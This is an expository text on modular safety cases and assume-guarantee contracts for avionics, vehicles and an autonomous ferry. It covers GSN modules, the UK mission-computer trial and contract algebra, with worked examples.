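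The estimate for a new application depends on the wording of the general modules. ResourcingArg is the argument that the platform has enough resources for every application. Suppose applications A and B each use 40% of the processor and application C needs 30%. If ResourcingArg covers only A and B, it doesn't cover the new total of 110%, and engineers would have to reopen it. They can leave it unchanged if it covers every configuration whose allocations add up to at most 100%. ConfigurationRulesArg would then contain this limit, and engineers working on SpecificConfigArg would find that the three applications exceed it. With claims worded this way, the figure of 12 unaffected modules is plausible.

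When a change leaves some modules unaffected, engineers save work only if the certifying authority agrees not to review those modules again. Kelly finds a precedent in ARINC 651, a 1991 industry guide to integrated avionics, which separates approval of the shared platform, each function and their combination. The guide encourages talks with regulators about how much credit engineers should get for following set rules between the parts. It does not explain how to write or manage the safety arguments for those parts.

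### How to word claims at the boundary

Three drafting rules should make it easier to replace a module without disturbing its neighbours.

A module's context should be as broad as its argument allows. If one module assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C and another assumes 20 to 30°C, 20°C is the only temperature at which both arguments hold, and Kelly treats the two contexts as inconsistent. But a module that covers 10 to 30°C needs evidence for the whole range.

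A goal requiring support should state the minimum acceptable requirement rather than the preferred one. Suppose a function is acceptably safe with a sensor that fails at most once in 10,000 hours, but its designers would prefer once in 100,000. If the goal specifies the preferred figure, engineers have to reject a sensor that fails once in 50,000 hours, even though it is good enough. Kelly recommends also recording the preferred figure where possible, as long as it is clearly distinguished from the minimum.

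The last rule is to refer to ends, not means. An application's module should cite the claim that the platform keeps programs' memory apart, without naming the mechanism. Engineers can then install another vendor's mechanism without changing the application's argument. However, this makes shared weaknesses harder to see. If the same chip both separates memory and detects faults, two claims that mention only the results look independent. Engineers can still find the connection if both modules list their evidence and context in full, which is a good reason for the grey-box interface.

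### Interactions that belong to no single part

Bate and Kelly accept that accidents often come from combinations of events that no single part contains, which is the obvious objection to dividing a safety case. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for the view that independent component failures pose relatively low risks. But they argue that a modular case can still cover combined effects and interactions by addressing them in separate modules.

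Pygott's template, which Kelly reproduces, gives examples of what such modules must cover. At start-up, a fast program may report a slower one as failed only because the slower one has not begun to communicate. The system then moves the supposedly failed program to spare hardware, and repeated false alarms could use up much of the spare capacity before any real fault occurs. At shut-down, a program that supplies data to the engine manager may close first and leave the engine manager to run up uncontrollably. Both problems can occur without a broken component, and both belong in TransientArg in Kelly's architecture.

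Small risks can also add up. Suppose the avionics are allowed to cause at most one aircraft loss per million flight hours, and ten modules each meet a limit of one loss per five million. Together they could cause two losses per million hours, twice the permitted rate. Pygott asks for a separate analysis of the remaining risks, such as a fault tree, to show that the total is acceptable.

Bates and colleagues compare two safety cases for their stores management system, one with a separate module for interactions and one without. The system's software has three main parts. Without the separate module, each part's argument has to cover that part's interactions and refer to similar claims in the other arguments, which can mean up to six cross-references. With it, each of the three arguments needs only one reference, to the claim that all hazardous interactions are safe. For ten parts, the number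 of references would fall from 90 to 10. But the engineers would still have to examine just as many interactions, since ten parts form 45 pairs and some hazards involve three or more parts.

In *High Level Organization of Safety Arguments*, Bates, Bate and McDermid first divide a safety case into a software module and a hardware module. This makes the arguments affected by a change easier to locate, but they expect so many links between the modules that the division would not suit long-term use. They therefore add a third module for whatever depends on both, such as the compiler and the software's run-time behaviour. A hardware change should then affect the hardware module strongly, the shared module weakly and the software module not at all, provided that it brings no new hazards to which the software contributes. This, too, is a prediction for a small example, not a measurement.

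Kelly's reply therefore shows where an argument about the whole system can go, but not how engineers find the interactions it must cover. Bates and colleagues would argue that there are no hazardous interactions because the contracts between components are correct, complete and valid, but they leave the details of that argument out of their paper. Rushby's Concorde example shows that completeness is the difficult part.

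Partitioning makes it easier to search for interactions in avionics, but engineers still have to give the search enough attention. In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly warns against uneven effort, because a weak part of a safety case can undermine stronger parts that depend on it. The interaction module therefore needs particular care, though perhaps no application team will regard it as its own.

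## The British trial on an aircraft mission computer

In 2006 the UK Ministry of Defence paid for a trial of Kelly's method on a real aircraft system. The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of BAE Systems and four other aerospace companies, ran the trial with Kelly's help. It chose the mission computer of an aircraft that the ministry was buying from BAE Systems. The computer had an integrated modular design, so its applications shared hardware.

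*The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes how the team wrote a modular safety case for the computer's software while the aircraft project wrote its conventional, undivided one. The project ran little risk because it could rely on the conventional case. The modular case was also full-scale, and the project could switch to it once the method was mature.

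The trial covered only software because the conventional safety case did too. It went only as far as dividing the safety case into modules, which the group calls modular certification. Incremental certification, in which engineers use that division to reassess only what a change affects, was still under development.

The companies wanted to reach that stage because changes were expensive to recertify. They had found that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertification depended on the size and complexity of the whole system, not of the change. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification, which gave them a reason to certify changes in batches.

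### Dependencies and guarantees

The team wrote dependency-guarantee relationships for each software element that the safety argument would rely on. Each relationship is an assume-guarantee contract that states a property the element guarantees and lists the dependencies, which are the properties the element needs from elsewhere to keep that guarantee.

Fenn and colleagues give an example with two elements. Element A provides guarantee G1 if dependency D1 holds. Element B provides guarantee G2 only if D2 and D3 both hold. G1 meets D2, and the engineers record this match in a dependency-guarantee contract. With invented contents, the example might read:

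| Element | Guarantee | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| A, sensor software | G1: a correct airspeed reading every 20 milliseconds | D1: the operating system runs A every 20 milliseconds |
| B, display software | G2: the pilot sees a correct speed that is at most 100 milliseconds old | D2: a correct airspeed reading every 20 milliseconds; D3: the display hardware works |

Once the engineers have matched G1 to D2, G2 depends on D1 and D3. The operating system may guarantee D1, but it will have its own dependencies, such as a working clock. If the display hardware fails, G2 fails too, however good the sensor software is.

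The chain can look complete when a dependency is missing from the lists, for example if nobody noticed that the display software also needs a certain amount of memory. The team looked for dependencies by hand in existing design documents and considered this adequate for the level of assurance the argument needed. Fenn and colleagues think a higher-risk system would need a more formal method, on which the group had done only initial research. They also expect greater benefits when engineers identify dependencies early, while they can still adjust the design.

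The argument modules then make claims about these guarantees. A module about one component often makes no claim about safety, and the safety argument appears only when engineers join the modules. This suits suppliers, who may know little about the hazards of the finished aircraft. A supplier can argue that its component has certain properties and list what it needs from others without knowing who they will be.

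### Where away goals and tables failed

Kelly's notation had three ways to show that a claim gets its support from another module, and the team had trouble with all of them:

- **Away goal.** If a team replaces the cited module or rewords the claim, someone has to edit every module that cites it. (Fenn and colleagues write that any change to the cited module forces such an edit, but this overstates the problem, since a team can put new evidence behind an unchanged claim.)
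- **Module reference.** This leaves the claim open, but the author still has to decide in advance which module will provide the support.
- **Hollow diamond.** This leaves the author free to choose the module later. But authors also use it for a claim that they do not yet know how to support, and it stays on the diagram after another module has supplied the argument. A reader can't tell a finished link from a gap.

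Kelly's contract tables were meant to record the links, but they had problems too. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the team was unsure what the tables should cover and struggled to fit in all the necessary information. The tables also had no place for the strategy that leads from one claim to the other. As inside a module, this reasoning can be complex and may need its own assumptions. Because the tables were separate from the diagrams, readers could not see the contracts in the argument itself.

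### A contract written as an argument

The group solved this by writing each contract in GSN, as a special kind of module. The claim that needs support points to the contract, and the contract points to the claims that provide that support.

In the group's example, applications on the computer should communicate only through predefined mechanisms. The Applications module therefore has a goal called No_Undesired_Comms, which claims that the architecture prevents undesired communications between applications. The Architecture module has a goal called Partitioning. The contract between the two modules contains:

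- No_Undesired_Comms, cited from the Applications module as the goal that needs support.
- Partitioning, cited from the Architecture module as the goal that provides it.
- A strategy that explains the step between them.
- The context of each goal, collected from its own module.
- A justification of why Partitioning is enough for No_Undesired_Comms within the context of the Applications module.

A context element lower down in the Architecture module's argument restricts the solution to two partitions, p and q. An engineer who collected only the context attached to Partitioning or above it would miss this restriction and think the claim covered every partition. Fenn and colleagues therefore require the contract to include any lower context that narrows the claim. If the computer also ran an application in a third partition, r, the contract would show that nobody had argued that r is isolated,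 and that No_Undesired_Comms lacks support there.

If the aircraft later gets a new platform, engineers can rewrite the contract to cite the new platform's claim and leave the Applications module unchanged. They still have to judge whether the new claim is good enough, but they can now do that in one place.

In GSN, authors normally may not attach support to an away goal, because an away goal only refers to a claim argued in another module. The group made an exception for contracts, which may support a cited goal if the goal's own module leaves it unsupported.

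Module authors also have to choose which of a module's goals to make public. Making more goals public makes the module easier to reuse, but it also makes it harder for engineers to assess how a change affects other modules. The group recommends that only a module's owner be able to make its goals public or private. It also suggests marking public goals that no other module uses, so that engineers can ignore them when they assess a change.

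### A weaker test for context

Kelly's procedure requires the modules' contexts to be consistent. Consistency would be easiest to show if the contexts were identical, but Fenn and colleagues consider that unrealistic when separate teams in different fields write the modules. For example, the context of Partitioning may refer to modes of the operating system. The team writing the Applications module may not know that these modes exist, so its context will not mention them. Partitioning may still support the Applications module's goal.

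The group therefore replaced the requirement for matching contexts with two others. The supporting claim must satisfy the claim that needs support throughout that claim's context, and it must be possible for all the contexts to be true at once.

Suppose Partitioning holds only while the operating system is in its normal mode, and No_Undesired_Comms must hold throughout a flight. The contract is valid if engineers can show that the system stays in normal mode from take-off to landing. If the system can restart in another mode during the flight, the contract fails.

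Requiring only that all contexts can be true at once would let SCSC's Monday-to-Friday claim support the all-week goal, because both contexts apply on a Tuesday. The requirement to cover the whole context of the supported goal rules this out. Fenn and colleagues still describe context compatibility as a complex issue that needs further work.

### Modules inside modules

As the number of modules grew, the links between them began to obscure the main argument. The group responded with module containment, in which every module belongs to exactly one containing module and only modules in the same container can refer to it.

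Kelly's avionics architecture has 14 modules. If each can refer to every other, there are 182 possible references (14 × 13). Grouping the modules into two containers of seven reduces the total to 86, with 42 inside each container and two between the containers. Fenn and colleagues found containment effective in managing the complexity of large arguments, but reported no measurements.

### When the method pays

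The group begins by predicting how a system will change, because module boundaries help most when they contain the changes that actually happen. In the trial, it identified many possible sources of change, including new requirements from the ministry, aircrew or regulators, different uses of the aircraft, faults that need fixing, and obsolete hardware or system maintenance tools. There are far too many possible combinations to analyse, so engineers select a smaller set by likelihood, size, frequency, complexity and relevance to safety. The best boundaries for one change may be poor for another, and the best way to divide the safety case may conflict with the best design of the system.

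Fenn and colleagues list five criteria for deciding whether the method is worthwhile:

1. **Expected changes.** Would they affect less of a modular case than of an undivided one, and would this outweigh the extra analysis at the start?
2. **Reuse.** Could other systems use the modules in a compatible context? Modules general enough for reuse cost more to write and maintain.
3. **Modular design.** Can engineers argue about the parts separately, isolate their interactions and show that they do not interfere with each other, all to the required level of assurance?
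4. **Bought-in components.** Will the vendor provide an argument module, or at least enough evidence for the buyer to write one?
5. **Size and complexity.** Is the system large enough for the savings to matter?

They add that the customer has to support the approach and the project needs adequate tools and trained people. The group tried its method for assessing these criteria on a helicopter case study.

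The first criterion can be decisive. Suppose a modular case costs an extra £12 million to write and reduces the cost of recertifying each change from £10 million to £6 million. It breaks even at the third change. The method loses money if the aircraft changes only twice, or if the changes cross module boundaries.

These figures are invented because neither account of the trial gives a measured saving in recertification cost. The group aimed to lower this cost, but the trial could not test whether it had because it stopped before incremental certification. The trial did show, according to Fenn and colleagues, that a modular approach is feasible for this type of computer. In 2020 the benefits were still largely expected rather than shown. Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020) write in *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel(SACM)* that the benefits have "long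 been postulated", and credit the working group with showing how engineers could adopt the approach for real systems.

### What the GSN standard adopted

Version 3 of the GSN standard, from 2021, includes most of the trial's proposals. Contract modules have their own symbol, and a goal that awaits a contract has a different mark from the hollow diamond. Contracts may support a cited goal, and modules may contain other modules. A module can publish a claim from a module inside it if it also publishes the claim's context.

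SCSC also kept the older methods, so authors can still link modules with away goals, ideally with a table to check that they have covered everything. A table alone is enough for simple matches. SCSC recommends a contract in GSN when the two modules' claims do not correspond exactly and the match needs an argument.

The standard closes two gaps in Kelly's procedure. An author who uses an away goal now also asserts that its context is consistent with the context of the goal it supports. Engineers also add a fourth step to Kelly's three, in which they confirm that the supporting claims are at least as strong as the claim they support. The instructions for checking context mention inherited context, but they do not explicitly mention restrictions further down the argument, such as the restriction to partitions p and q.

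Module interfaces have become less open than Kelly's grey box. SCSC requires an interface to list the context relevant to the listed goals, but only the evidence that the author has made public. This lets companies protect commercially sensitive parts of an argument. But engineers who see only the interfaces may not find out that two modules rely on results from the same faulty test tool.

The standard also warns that document control can undo the benefits of modularity. Suppose module A cites version 1 of module B, and B cites version 1 of A. A small correction to B creates version 2, so A needs a new version to cite it, and then B needs another to cite the new A. SCSC suggests keeping the version numbers in a separate index of the whole safety case.

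### Tracing a change through the safety case

The working group set out its full method in 2012 as the Modular Software Safety Case process. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat explain in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* that the process divides the software into blocks, each with exactly one argument module. A block can contain several components, so each component does not need its own module. The process keeps dependency-guarantee contracts, which match properties of blocks, separate from safety case contracts, which match claims in arguments.

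Jaradat and colleagues applied the main steps of the process to fuel-level estimation software from the Swedish truck maker Scania. They report that the process lacks both detailed guidelines and a clear example for handling a change's impact on the safety case. This is a serious omission, since the main reason for dividing the case was to reduce the cost of changes. They add that GSN can help engineers see which claims to question after a change, but not whether those claims are still true.

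In earlier work they proposed labelling each item of evidence with its own version number and the version numbers of the documents or results used to produce it. Suppose engineers test how long a component lasts, use the result in an analysis of its failure modes, and use that analysis in a fault tree. If the component changes and the engineers repeat the test, software could follow the labels and flag both the analysis and the fault tree as out of date. An engineer would then have to decide whether the conclusions still hold.

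### How precise the notation is

Software that edits or checks safety cases needs exact rules about which diagrams are valid. Denney, Pai and Whiteside found in *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases* that an earlier version of the GSN standard had few restrictions on how elements connect and no mathematical definition of what a diagram means (a formal semantics).

Denney and colleagues supplied stricter rules. Leaving context aside, a goal may lead to a strategy or to evidence but never directly to another goal, which the standard allows. A strategy may lead only to goals, and no element may support two others. They acknowledge that security arguments often use the same evidence for several claims, which their software allows but their theory does not. They prove from their definitions that a tool can fold part of an argument into a single box without changing the underlying argument.

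They call an argument fully developed if every goal in it leads to evidence. A single module would often fail this test, because a goal that still needs a contract has no evidence beneath it. Their paper leaves modules, contracts and away goals out of its scope.

The modular part of the current standard is still unclear about what a module reference means. It defines the reference to mean that the whole argument in the named module supports the goal, but its guidance also treats a goal with such a reference as one that a contract will link to the other module. In the trial, the reference meant that some claim in the module would support the goal, and the contract would specify which claim. Software that checks an argument has to be given the meaning the author intended.

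*GSN and SACM* matches GSN's contract modules to an equivalent element in SACM, a standard data model for such arguments. This can help different tools represent the same contract, but it does not show that the contract's reasoning is sound. *Large Scale Assurance* (2023), a set of slides, calls modularization a "syntactic vehicle" for connecting parts of a case and says such cases do not support mathematical composition.

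A module's interface does not have to record which claims depend on which, so it may not reveal a circular argument. Suppose module A offers claims P and R and needs claim Q, while module B offers Q and needs P. If A uses Q only to support R, the argument is sound. If A uses Q to support P, then P and Q depend on each other and neither has independent support. A's interface can look the same in both cases. The group's dependency-guarantee relationships would reveal the loop, because they list the dependencies of each guarantee separately.

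## The logic of assume-guarantee contracts, and Rushby's extension to failures

Components can rely on each other in a loop, as claims P and Q did. Some of these loops are harmless, and computer scientists have worked out which. Their answer is part of a mathematical theory of what engineers can conclude about a combined system from the contracts of its components.

The theory began with programs that run at the same time. A precondition and a postcondition describe an operation well enough if nothing else changes its data while it runs. Suppose, however, that two programs sell seats for a theatre with five left. The first checks that three seats are free, but before it subtracts them from the count, the second sells four. The first program's precondition was true when it started, but subtracting three now leaves a count of minus two.

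*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) explains that Jones's 1983 method deals with this by adding two conditions. A rely condition states how much interference from other programs an operation can tolerate, and a guarantee condition limits what the operation itself may do to shared variables. The first booking program might rely on the number of free seats not falling while it runs, and the second would then have to guarantee that it waits. Benveniste and colleagues extend the idea from programs to whole systems, where contracts can also cover timing, energy and physical quantities.

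### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A behaviour, in this theory, is one complete record of the variables that matter, such as a voltage, a sensor reading and a temperature during one run. A property is the set of all behaviours in which it is true, and a component is the set of all behaviours that it allows. A component M meets a contract with assumption A and guarantee G when

M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, whenever M's behavior fits the assumption, the guarantee also holds. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, restate the theory and prove its main results with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

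The maker of a sensor that measures the water temperature in a tank assumes that the supply voltage stays in range and guarantees that the reading is within 1 degree of the true temperature. If the voltage drops below that range and the reading is 3 degrees off, the sensor has still met its contract. By the same logic, the Ariane 5 inertial unit would have met the contract sketched earlier, because the launcher's motion made the contract's assumption false.

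Every component therefore meets a contract whose assumption can never be true, so Benveniste and colleagues name two minimum conditions. A contract is compatible if some environment can satisfy its assumption, and consistent if some component can meet the contract.

Before comparing or joining contracts, engineers widen each guarantee from G to G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours in which the assumption fails. The sensor's widened guarantee is that the error is at most 1 degree or the voltage is out of range. As *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) puts it, the guarantee holds automatically when the assumption doesn't. Widening doesn't change which components meet the contract or which surroundings it accepts, and *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) treats contracts that match on both as equivalent. Without widening,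 the calculations below would require 1-degree accuracy at any voltage, which the maker never promised.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

A′ and G′ belong to the new contract, and both guarantees are in their widened form. A larger set is a weaker demand because more behaviours satisfy it. If the old sensor needs 4.5 to 5.5 volts, a new one that is accurate to 0.5 degrees between 4 and 6 volts refines the old sensor's contract. A third sensor that accepts 4 to 6 volts but is accurate only to 1.5 degrees does not refine that contract.

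Refinement lets separate teams replace parts without consulting each other. According to a lemma in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), if each of two new contracts refines the one it replaces, the new pair together refines the old pair. The lemma gives only a sufficient condition, so the third sensor might still be good enough for a particular tank, but engineers have to check the rest of the system to find out.

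### Joining a sensor and a controller

A controller now uses the sensor's reading to run the tank's heater. It assumes that the reading is within 2 degrees of the truth, and guarantees that the water stays within 5 degrees of the set temperature. With widened guarantees, the contract for the two together is

- joint guarantee: G = G₁ ∩ G₂
- joint assumption: A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The joint guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The joint assumption is that if both components keep their contracts, then both of their assumptions are true. It therefore holds whenever a component has broken its contract, and it does not require the surroundings to supply anything that the components already supply to each other.

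In the example, write V for "the voltage is in range", e for the sensor's error and T for "the water is within 5 degrees of the set temperature". The calculation runs as follows:

1. The sensor's widened guarantee is: e ≤ 1, or not V.
2. The controller's widened guarantee is: T, or e > 2.
3. At least one guarantee fails if V is true and e > 1, or if e ≤ 2 and T is false.
4. The joint assumption is therefore: V and e ≤ 2, or V and e > 1, or e ≤ 2 and not T.

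Every error is either at most 2 or more than 1, so the first two cases in step 4 cover every behaviour with the voltage in range. In the last case the controller has broken its own contract, and nobody outside can count on that happening. The assumption about the voltage remains, but the assumption about the reading is gone because the sensor satisfies it.

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for guarantees that haven't been widened. It also points out that variables used only between the components, such as e here, should not appear in the user's contract. Without e, the heating system's contract guarantees that the water stays within 5 degrees of the set temperature as long as the user keeps the voltage in range.

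The following cases show what happens as the error grows:

| Voltage | Error | Sensor | Controller | Water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In range | 0.8 degrees | Keeps its contract | Can rely on the reading | Within 5 degrees |
| In range | 1.5 degrees | Breaks its contract | Can still rely on the reading | Within 5 degrees |
| In range | 3 degrees | Breaks its contract | Owes nothing | No assurance |
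| Out of range | 3 degrees | Keeps its contract | Owes nothing | No assurance |

At an error of 1.5 degrees, the joint guarantee has failed because it includes the sensor's guarantee of accuracy to within 1 degree. The water is still fine because the controller can tolerate a larger error than the sensor's guarantee allows. The two rows with an error of 3 degrees look the same at the tank, but the sensor's maker is responsible for the first and whoever supplies the power is responsible for the second.

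The same calculation can be used to check a change of design. If the buyer chooses a sensor whose contract guarantees accuracy only to within 1.5 degrees, the voltage is still the only remaining assumption, because 1.5 is within the 2 degrees that the controller assumes. If the contract guarantees only 3 degrees, the sensor can meet it with an error of 2.5 degrees and still violate the controller's assumption. The joint assumption then requires that the error never fall between 2 and 3 degrees, which nobody outside the system can ensure at any voltage.

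*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the joint contract as the strongest one that the system is certain to meet if each component meets its own. Benveniste and colleagues also prove that, for contracts of this kind, engineers get the same joint contract whether they join A to B and then add C, or join B to C first and then add A. Kelly had claimed the same for argument modules without proving it.

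These results depend on how the theory represents the joining of two components. Kastenbaum and colleagues model the joined system as the set of behaviours that both components allow, M₁ ∩ M₂, so joining can rule out behaviours but never add one. The sensor therefore keeps all its properties in the finished system. In a real computer, though, a program may do something it would never have done alone because another program has overwritten its memory.

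### When two components rely on each other

The sensor did not depend on the controller, so the reasoning could start with the sensor. When components depend on each other in a loop, there may be no such starting point. The statements "A is true if B is true" and "B is true if A is true" both hold when A and B are false, so together they prove neither A nor B.

*A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method* (Ishii, 2024) gives an example. A counter adds each input to a running total, which starts at 0, and outputs the new total. Its output is never negative if its input is never negative. A second component receives the counter's output and feeds it back to the counter as input. This component's output is also never negative if its input is never negative.

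If the second component is a wire, the first component's input equals its output. The first component adds 0 to its input, so both values can be −5. Both conditional statements are then true, even though both numbers are negative.

When one contract assumes B to guarantee A and another assumes A to guarantee B, the contract algebra shows the circularity in their joint assumption, which is that at least one of A and B is true. Somebody outside the loop would still have to establish that, which is impossible if both properties are internal to the system.

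In Ishii's version the second component is a delay, which returns each output one round later. That gives the loop a beginning. If the delay starts by sending 1, the counter's outputs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The proof then goes round by round:

1. In the first round the delay sends its starting value, which is not negative. This does not depend on the counter.
2. The counter adds this to a total that is not negative, so its output isn't negative either.
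3. In the next round the delay returns that output, and the argument repeats.

If the delay started with −1, the outputs would be −1, −2, −4, −8, and the proof would fail at step 1, because reasoning around a loop needs a first step that can be proved on its own.

Rushby cites a general rule of this sort by K. L. McMillan from 1999. In the rule's simplest form, engineers show that each component keeps its guarantee at any time step if the other has kept its own at all earlier steps. There can then be no first failure, because both components would have kept their guarantees at every step before it and so must also keep them at that step. One component may also rely on the other's behaviour in the same step, as Ishii's counter does, but if both do, the argument becomes circular again. Ishii therefore requires that no two outputs depend on each other within a round. Rushby used PVS, another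 program for formal proofs, to check that McMillan's rule is sound.

He suggests an application in avionics. In the Time-Triggered Architecture (TTA), a design for safety-critical data buses, the computers must keep their clocks synchronised and agree on which of them are working. Engineers had verified each service using assumptions about the other.

The rule covers only components that always keep their guarantees. Suppose the delay sends one wrong value at step 1,000 because of a temporary fault. From step 1,001 onwards, the delay has not kept its guarantee at every earlier step, so the proof establishes nothing about the counter for the rest of the flight.

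### Separate contracts for normal and abnormal behaviour

Rushby identifies this as the difference between verification and certification. Verification shows that a system works correctly, while certification also has to show that it cannot go badly wrong, even when other things are going wrong. Assume-guarantee reasoning came from verification, where a contract can end when its assumption fails, but an aircraft has to keep flying even then.

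Rushby's example is a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Its software may normally use sensor data from the engine controller, but it must also be able to check that the data are recent and undamaged, and to respond safely if they aren't. Whoever certifies the reverser therefore has to make assumptions about how the engine controller behaves after it has failed.

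Some components can be safe without any assumptions about the others. This is a demanding standard, because such a component must stay safe whatever the others do, even if their behavior looks like sabotage. Many avionics functions need to assume a little about other components. The reverser, for example, may have to assume that the engine controller never loses control of the engine, but the engine's own certification has to establish this anyway.

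Rushby proposes to divide each component's assumptions and guarantees into a normal set and one or more abnormal sets, arranged in levels. For the water tank, they might be:

| Level | Sensor's guarantee | Controller's guarantee if the sensor is at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | The reading is within 1 degree | The water stays within 5 degrees of the set temperature |
| 1 | The reading is within 3 degrees, with a warning | The water never exceeds 60°C |
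| 2 | No reading, but a fault signal | The heater stays off |

An error of 3 degrees no longer ends all assurance, as long as the warning comes with it. Without the warning, the controller would treat the reading as normal.

### Partitioning and the three properties

These contracts describe only the values that components exchange, so partitioning has to protect the controller's memory and processor time from a failed sensor program. With partitioning, a failed component can harm others only by sending them wrong data or doing its own job wrongly, and contracts can describe both. In terms of the set theory, partitioning justifies the assumption that joining components adds no new behaviour.

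Rushby relies on a different part of the same component to keep the abnormal guarantee, because failed software that can't be trusted to respect another program's memory can't be trusted to keep a guarantee either. If an engine controller's software fails, for example, a mechanical backup may control the engine or shut it down. This works only if the software's failure can't damage the backup, so partitioning is necessary inside components as well as between them.

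Each component also needs a fault hypothesis, which says what failures the argument covers. The internal part specifies the kinds, numbers and arrival rates of faults inside the component. The external part consists of its abnormal assumptions about others. Engineers then have to establish three properties:

- **Safe function.** The component performs its function safely under every combination of faults that the hypothesis allows.
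- **True guarantees.** Under the same combinations, it satisfies at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
- **Controlled failure.** If its internal faults are no worse than level i, and every component it interacts with delivers level i or better, it also delivers level i or better.

The last property prevents what Rushby calls a domino effect. For example, the tank's sensor might develop a level 1 fault. The controller stops relying fully on the reading and switches to a backup heater with its own thermostat. This heater draws more current, the supply voltage falls below the sensor's operating range, and the sensor drops to level 2. The controller then turns the heating off, so a small fault has left the tank cold even though each response was reasonable. This violates controlled failure, because the sensor delivered level 2 when its own fault and the controller were both at level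 1. The designers could restore the property by adding a current limit to the controller's level 1 guarantee.

The way components communicate can also spread failures. A sender that waits for the receiver to acknowledge each message may wait for ever if the receiver has failed. Rushby follows the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in recommending interfaces where data may flow both ways but neither side controls the other's progress. The receiver then has to cope with missing or old data. A simple precaution is to set a value to zero after reading it, so that the program can tell next time whether a new one has arrived.

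All three properties depend on the fault hypothesis, and the hypothesis used for Ariane 5 covered only random hardware failures. Rushby also presents his scheme informally. The rule checked in PVS covers one assumption and one guarantee per component. He leaves extending the proof to several levels, and showing that the three properties are enough, for later work.

### From design contracts to a safety argument

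*Constructing Product-Line Safety Cases from Contract-Based Specifications* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2019) gives rules for turning contracts between components into an argument that an assessor can read. The rules are for product lines, which are families of products that share components in different combinations. Car and truck makers may have hundreds of thousands of valid configurations, far too many to write a safety case for each.

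The method starts from a tree with the whole system at the top and its smallest components at the bottom. Each component has at least one contract, and lines between the contracts show which statement fulfils which. The tree must satisfy three conditions:

1. A neighbouring component's guarantee, or an assumption of the larger component that contains it, fulfils each assumption.
2. A guarantee from inside a composite component fulfils each of that component's own guarantees.
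3. The lines never form a loop.

Nešić and colleagues then state a theorem that the whole system meets its contract if each of the smallest components meets its own contract and each line represents a valid logical step. The theorem also requires that components keep their properties when engineers join them, which was also an assumption of the set model. The ban on loops makes the reasoning safe without McMillan's rule, but it also excludes sound cases such as the counter with the delay.

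To cover a product line, the engineers give each component, assumption and guarantee a formula specifying which configurations include it. They then check that every configuration with an assumption also has something that fulfils it. Their example is the fuel display in Scania's vehicles. One control unit estimates the fuel level for diesel vehicles and another for all other fuels, so every vehicle has an estimate. If the second unit's formula listed only gas, and Scania introduced an ethanol truck, the check would reveal that the display had no source of data, without anyone having to build or analyse that truck first. Twenty independent yes-or-no options allow more than a million configurations, and Scania has over 40,000 such features, though many combinations are invalid.

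The display's contract assumes that the ignition is on and guarantees that the indicated fuel volume is within 7% of the actual volume. With 400 litres in the tank, the display may indicate anything from 372 to 428 litres. The danger, as in Graydon and Bate's example, is that the driver runs out of fuel.

In GSN, the top goal for the display is that the system meets this contract in every configuration. Three strategies support this goal, one covering the formulas, another the logical steps between contracts, and the third the behaviour of the smallest components. A program could generate this structure from the contracts, with a placeholder for each item of evidence.

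*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) is by McGeorge and Glomsrud of DNV, a company that assesses ships and other industrial systems. They think few practising engineers would use such arguments, because the claims refer to theorems and definitions in contract theory. They use the theory only to decide which modules the safety case needs and how to connect them, so specialists can fill in the modules without learning it.

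A component module is an argument from a component's assumptions to its guarantee. A refinement module is an argument that one component's guarantee, or an assumption about the whole system, satisfies another component's assumption. In the tank example, one component module would show that the sensor is accurate to 1 degree at the right voltage, and another that the controller works with errors of up to 2 degrees. The refinement module would show that the sensor's accuracy is enough for the controller, which is trivial here but might need a long argument if the two companies measured error differently. Refinement modules have the same role as safety case contracts in GSN.

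McGeorge and Glomsrud also change one of Nešić and colleagues' rules. In the original method, a component's guarantee can directly fulfil a guarantee of the whole system, so the system's argument has to refer to that component. They insert an assumption between the two guarantees. Engineers can then state only what the system needs in its module, and identify the component that supplies it in a refinement module. If they switch to another supplier's component, they replace the component module and revise the refinement module, but leave the system's module unchanged.

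### An autonomous ferry

In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), McGeorge and Glomsrud apply this to an autonomous ferry. They had first tried to write one undivided case for its safe navigation. This proved impractical, because the argument needed too many elements and dependencies, and some of the parties who shared responsibility might not want to disclose their details to each other. In the modular version, each guarantee allocated to a component has its own module. The contracts for the navigation system look roughly like this:

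| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant to the location | Predicted positions and sizes of obstacles; data on the ferry's own state |
| Motion planning and control | A valid route and safe distance; the data above; positioning that brings the ferry into the desired state | A safe distance from obstacles; the next target state |
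| Dynamic positioning | A target state | The ferry reaches that state |
| Company that deploys the ferry | Nothing listed | A valid route and safe distance in the settings |

Dynamic positioning needs a target state from motion planning, which assumes that positioning works. If motion planning needs that assumption only for its guarantee to keep the ferry at a safe distance, there is no loop. If its guarantee to calculate the next target also needs the assumption, the two parts depend on each other, and the argument needs a proof over time steps. The published table does not show which assumptions belong to which guarantee, so separate modules for the two guarantees would have to specify them.

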